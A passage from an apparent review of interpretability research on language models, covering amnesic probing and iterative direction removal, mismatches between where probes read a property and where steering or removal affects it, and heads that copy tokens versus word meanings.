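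A small effect from removing a property at an early layer is hard to interpret, however, because the method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers can rebuild the property from the rest. After removal at any of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual.

Removing hundreds of directions can also destroy much more than the property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that, for two of three properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean and the mean of everything else. For part of speech, which has 12 classes,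 this lowered word accuracy to 86.9%, compared with 94.1% after removing 12 random directions. BERT therefore does use part of speech, but the loss was 7 points, compared with 21 when they repeated the original method and 32 in Elazar's results.

### A new probe after each removal

Many researchers use a much simpler test than Elazar's. They remove only the direction that one probe found and treat a large drop in performance as proof that the model needs the property, or no drop as proof that it doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that neither conclusion follows. Jiang trained small four-layer networks of several designs, including transformers and Mamba, an alternative that passes a running state along the text. The networks had to update an answer after every token in one of three tasks:

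- Parity: whether the number of 1s so far is odd.
- Permutations: the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements.
- Brackets: how many brackets are currently open.

After removing a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In a Mamba network on parity, the old probe had scored 98.7% and the new one scored 98.8%. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe scored within two points of the old one.

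A vector with two coordinates shows how this can happen. If the model stores a yes/no answer *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), a probe may use only the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can still read the answer from the second. The model's performance collapses if its later layers use the first coordinate and survives if they use the second, but the vector contains the answer in both cases.

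This objection is weaker for a mean difference. In the same example, the mean difference points along (1, 1), and removing it leaves nothing to read. More generally, write δ for the difference between the means of two classes. Removing a probe's direction *w*, scaled to length 1, leaves a difference of

$$\delta - (w \cdot \delta)\,w$$

which is zero only if *w* is parallel to δ. Removing δ itself always makes the two means equal, and logistic regression can then do no better than give every text the same probability. In the two-coordinate example from the start, with a mean difference of (2, 0) and a best classifier along (1, −0.5), a probe gets 88% right before any removal. A new probe gets 65% after the classifier's direction is gone, but 50% once the mean difference is.

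For a stricter test, Jiang used iterative removal, up to 100 of the 128 directions, and measured how much of a network's advantage over guessing disappeared:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}}$$

Removing one direction reduced performance on parity and permutations by at most 4.9%. Removing directions iteratively reduced performance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%. An appendix reports larger losses on parity from removing a single direction, 19% in Mamba and 32% in the transformer, so the contrast between single and iterative removal may be less sharp than the main results suggest. On brackets, removing 100 random directions also did serious damage, so removing 32 gives a fairer comparison. Removing 32 targeted directions reduced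 the transformer's performance by 83%, compared with 4% for 32 random ones.

The bracket result also shows that a model can depend on a simple tally of tokens. The number of open brackets is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, so a probe could compute it by adding up token scores. It couldn't compute parity this way, because parity with two tokens is the same exclusive-or as in Leung's prompts. Removal damaged the networks on both tasks. A large drop is therefore evidence that the model uses the direction, but we can't tell from the drop whether the direction carries a simple tally or something that takes more computation.

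Even Jiang's stricter test rarely removed everything. In one type of recurrent network, a new probe still scored 86% on parity after 100 removals, although the network had lost almost all its accuracy. In one Mamba run, by contrast, a probe could only guess after 23 removals, but the network solved the task as well as before. Information may survive in a form that no linear probe can read. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), for example, a small neural network detected one family of concepts at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B with 91% accuracy, while the logit lens didn't detect it until layer 20. The logit lens is a stricter test than a trained linear probe, though, so the gap between linear and nonlinear probes may be smaller.

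Jiang found similar effects in two pretrained models after fine-tuning them on parity. Removing up to 256 directions reduced Pythia-160M's advantage by 71% and Mamba-130M's by 89%, compared with at most 2.4% for random directions. The reductions varied widely between training runs, and most of the removals were incomplete.

### Where to read and where to intervene

A probe can be most accurate at one layer while an intervention has the most effect at another. Jiang's bracket probe for Pythia-160M was most accurate at the last of the 12 layers, but removing its direction did the most damage at the eighth, where accuracy fell by 30 points. In the 24-layer Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at the last layer and removal did the most damage at the twentieth. Because these tests removed a single direction, they measure how fragile the model is at each layer, not where it depends on the information.

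Removing a single probe direction in the last few layers has little effect, but the whole vector at Mamba's next-to-last layer nearly determines the answer. When Jiang copied that vector from one bracket prompt into another, the patch recovered 98% of the gap in the answer's score.

With sentiment, too, early steering can work better than late steering. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) tested a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole text over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Steering layers 5 to 7 changed the share of positive texts by 74 points, from 2% to 76%. The same steering at layers 9 to 11 changed it by 60 points, although probes were most accurate in layers 8 to 11. According to the paper, steering earlier has a larger effect because the change passes through more layers, which amplify it. We can't tell from the share of positive texts whether the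 steering worked through words or through approval.

Later layers can also cancel a change. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding a probe's direction at one layer shifted the readings of other probes for a few layers, but then the effect disappeared and the model behaved as before. When the researchers added directions over a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. A failed attempt to change the output by adding a direction at a single layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use that direction.

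Li and Subramani found a mismatch in the middle layers of some models, where a few axes account for most of the variation. Probes still read grammatical features such as tense accurately there, but steering those features was less effective. They measured steering by whether it changed a probe's prediction, however, so the result concerns the geometry of those layers more than the model's behaviour. If a probe has weights *w*, steering changes its score by

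$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) - w \cdot h = \alpha\, w \cdot v$$

whether or not any later layer uses *v*.

In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, removing the direction suppressed the concept about equally at any layer. Suppression here means that the two classes of text moved closer together inside the model, which may not change what it writes. Removal in late layers did the least damage to other abilities, so the best place to intervene was after the concept's allocation zone. Henry had predicted that it would be in the middle of the zone.

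### One route for tokens and another for meanings

A direct way to separate word information from meaning is to find the parts of the model that use each. Each layer's attention consists of several heads, which copy information between positions in different ways. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters for heads that copy exact tokens and heads that copy whole words by meaning.

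The researchers used a prompt in which a string of random tokens comes before a word such as "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The random tokens and the "w" then appear again, so the model can predict "ax" by copying. In a second prompt, the researchers replaced the first half with other tokens, leaving nothing to copy. They then patched one head's output from the first prompt into the second, at the token just before the repeated word.

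A head that copies one token at a time should help with "w", the next token. If the patch instead raises the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead, the head has probably carried the whole word. With *c*₂ for a word's second token, a head's concept-copying score is the average gain over all the test words:

$$\text{score} = \text{average of } \big[P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{unpatched})\big]$$

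The token-copying score used random tokens instead of words and measured the probability of the very next token. The two rankings shared few top heads. Concept-copying heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, while token-copying heads were more scattered and more often in late layers.

Feucht and colleagues then switched off each group of heads by replacing its outputs with averages from unrelated text. In Llama-2-7B, switching off the concept-copying heads hurt translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms, but not verbatim copying. Switching off the token-copying heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left the other tasks intact. The model could copy ordinary English words using either group. With 32 token-copying heads switched off, Llama-2-7B paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat exactly, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single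 expression.

The concept-copying heads also worked across languages. Patching the outputs of the top 80 from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one made the model give the word from the first prompt in Chinese. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B and for single-token words. "Concept" here means the meaning of one word or name, so these results don't show that the same heads carry the sentiment of "not wonderful".

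Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the heads to separate the two kinds of information within a single vector. Each head has a value matrix *V* and an output matrix *O*, and multiplying a vector by *OV* gives what the head would copy from it. They added these products over the top 80 heads of one kind:

$$L = \sum_{\text{heads}} O\,V$$

They then tested whether analogies work as vector arithmetic, for example whether "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" lies closest to "Beijing". Accuracy reached 80% with the concept-copying heads, compared with 47% for the raw vectors from Llama-2-7B. The token-copying heads worked better for changes in spelling, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" giving "dancing".

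Both results came from the same vectors, so a model can hold a word's form and its meaning at the same position and depth, for different heads to use. A sentiment probe at that depth could draw on either. To find out which, researchers could apply both maps to the probe's direction and compare how much of the direction each map preserves, with random directions as a baseline. They could also switch off one group of heads at a time while steering with the direction. If the effect on the verdict depends on the token-copying heads, the direction probably works through particular words.
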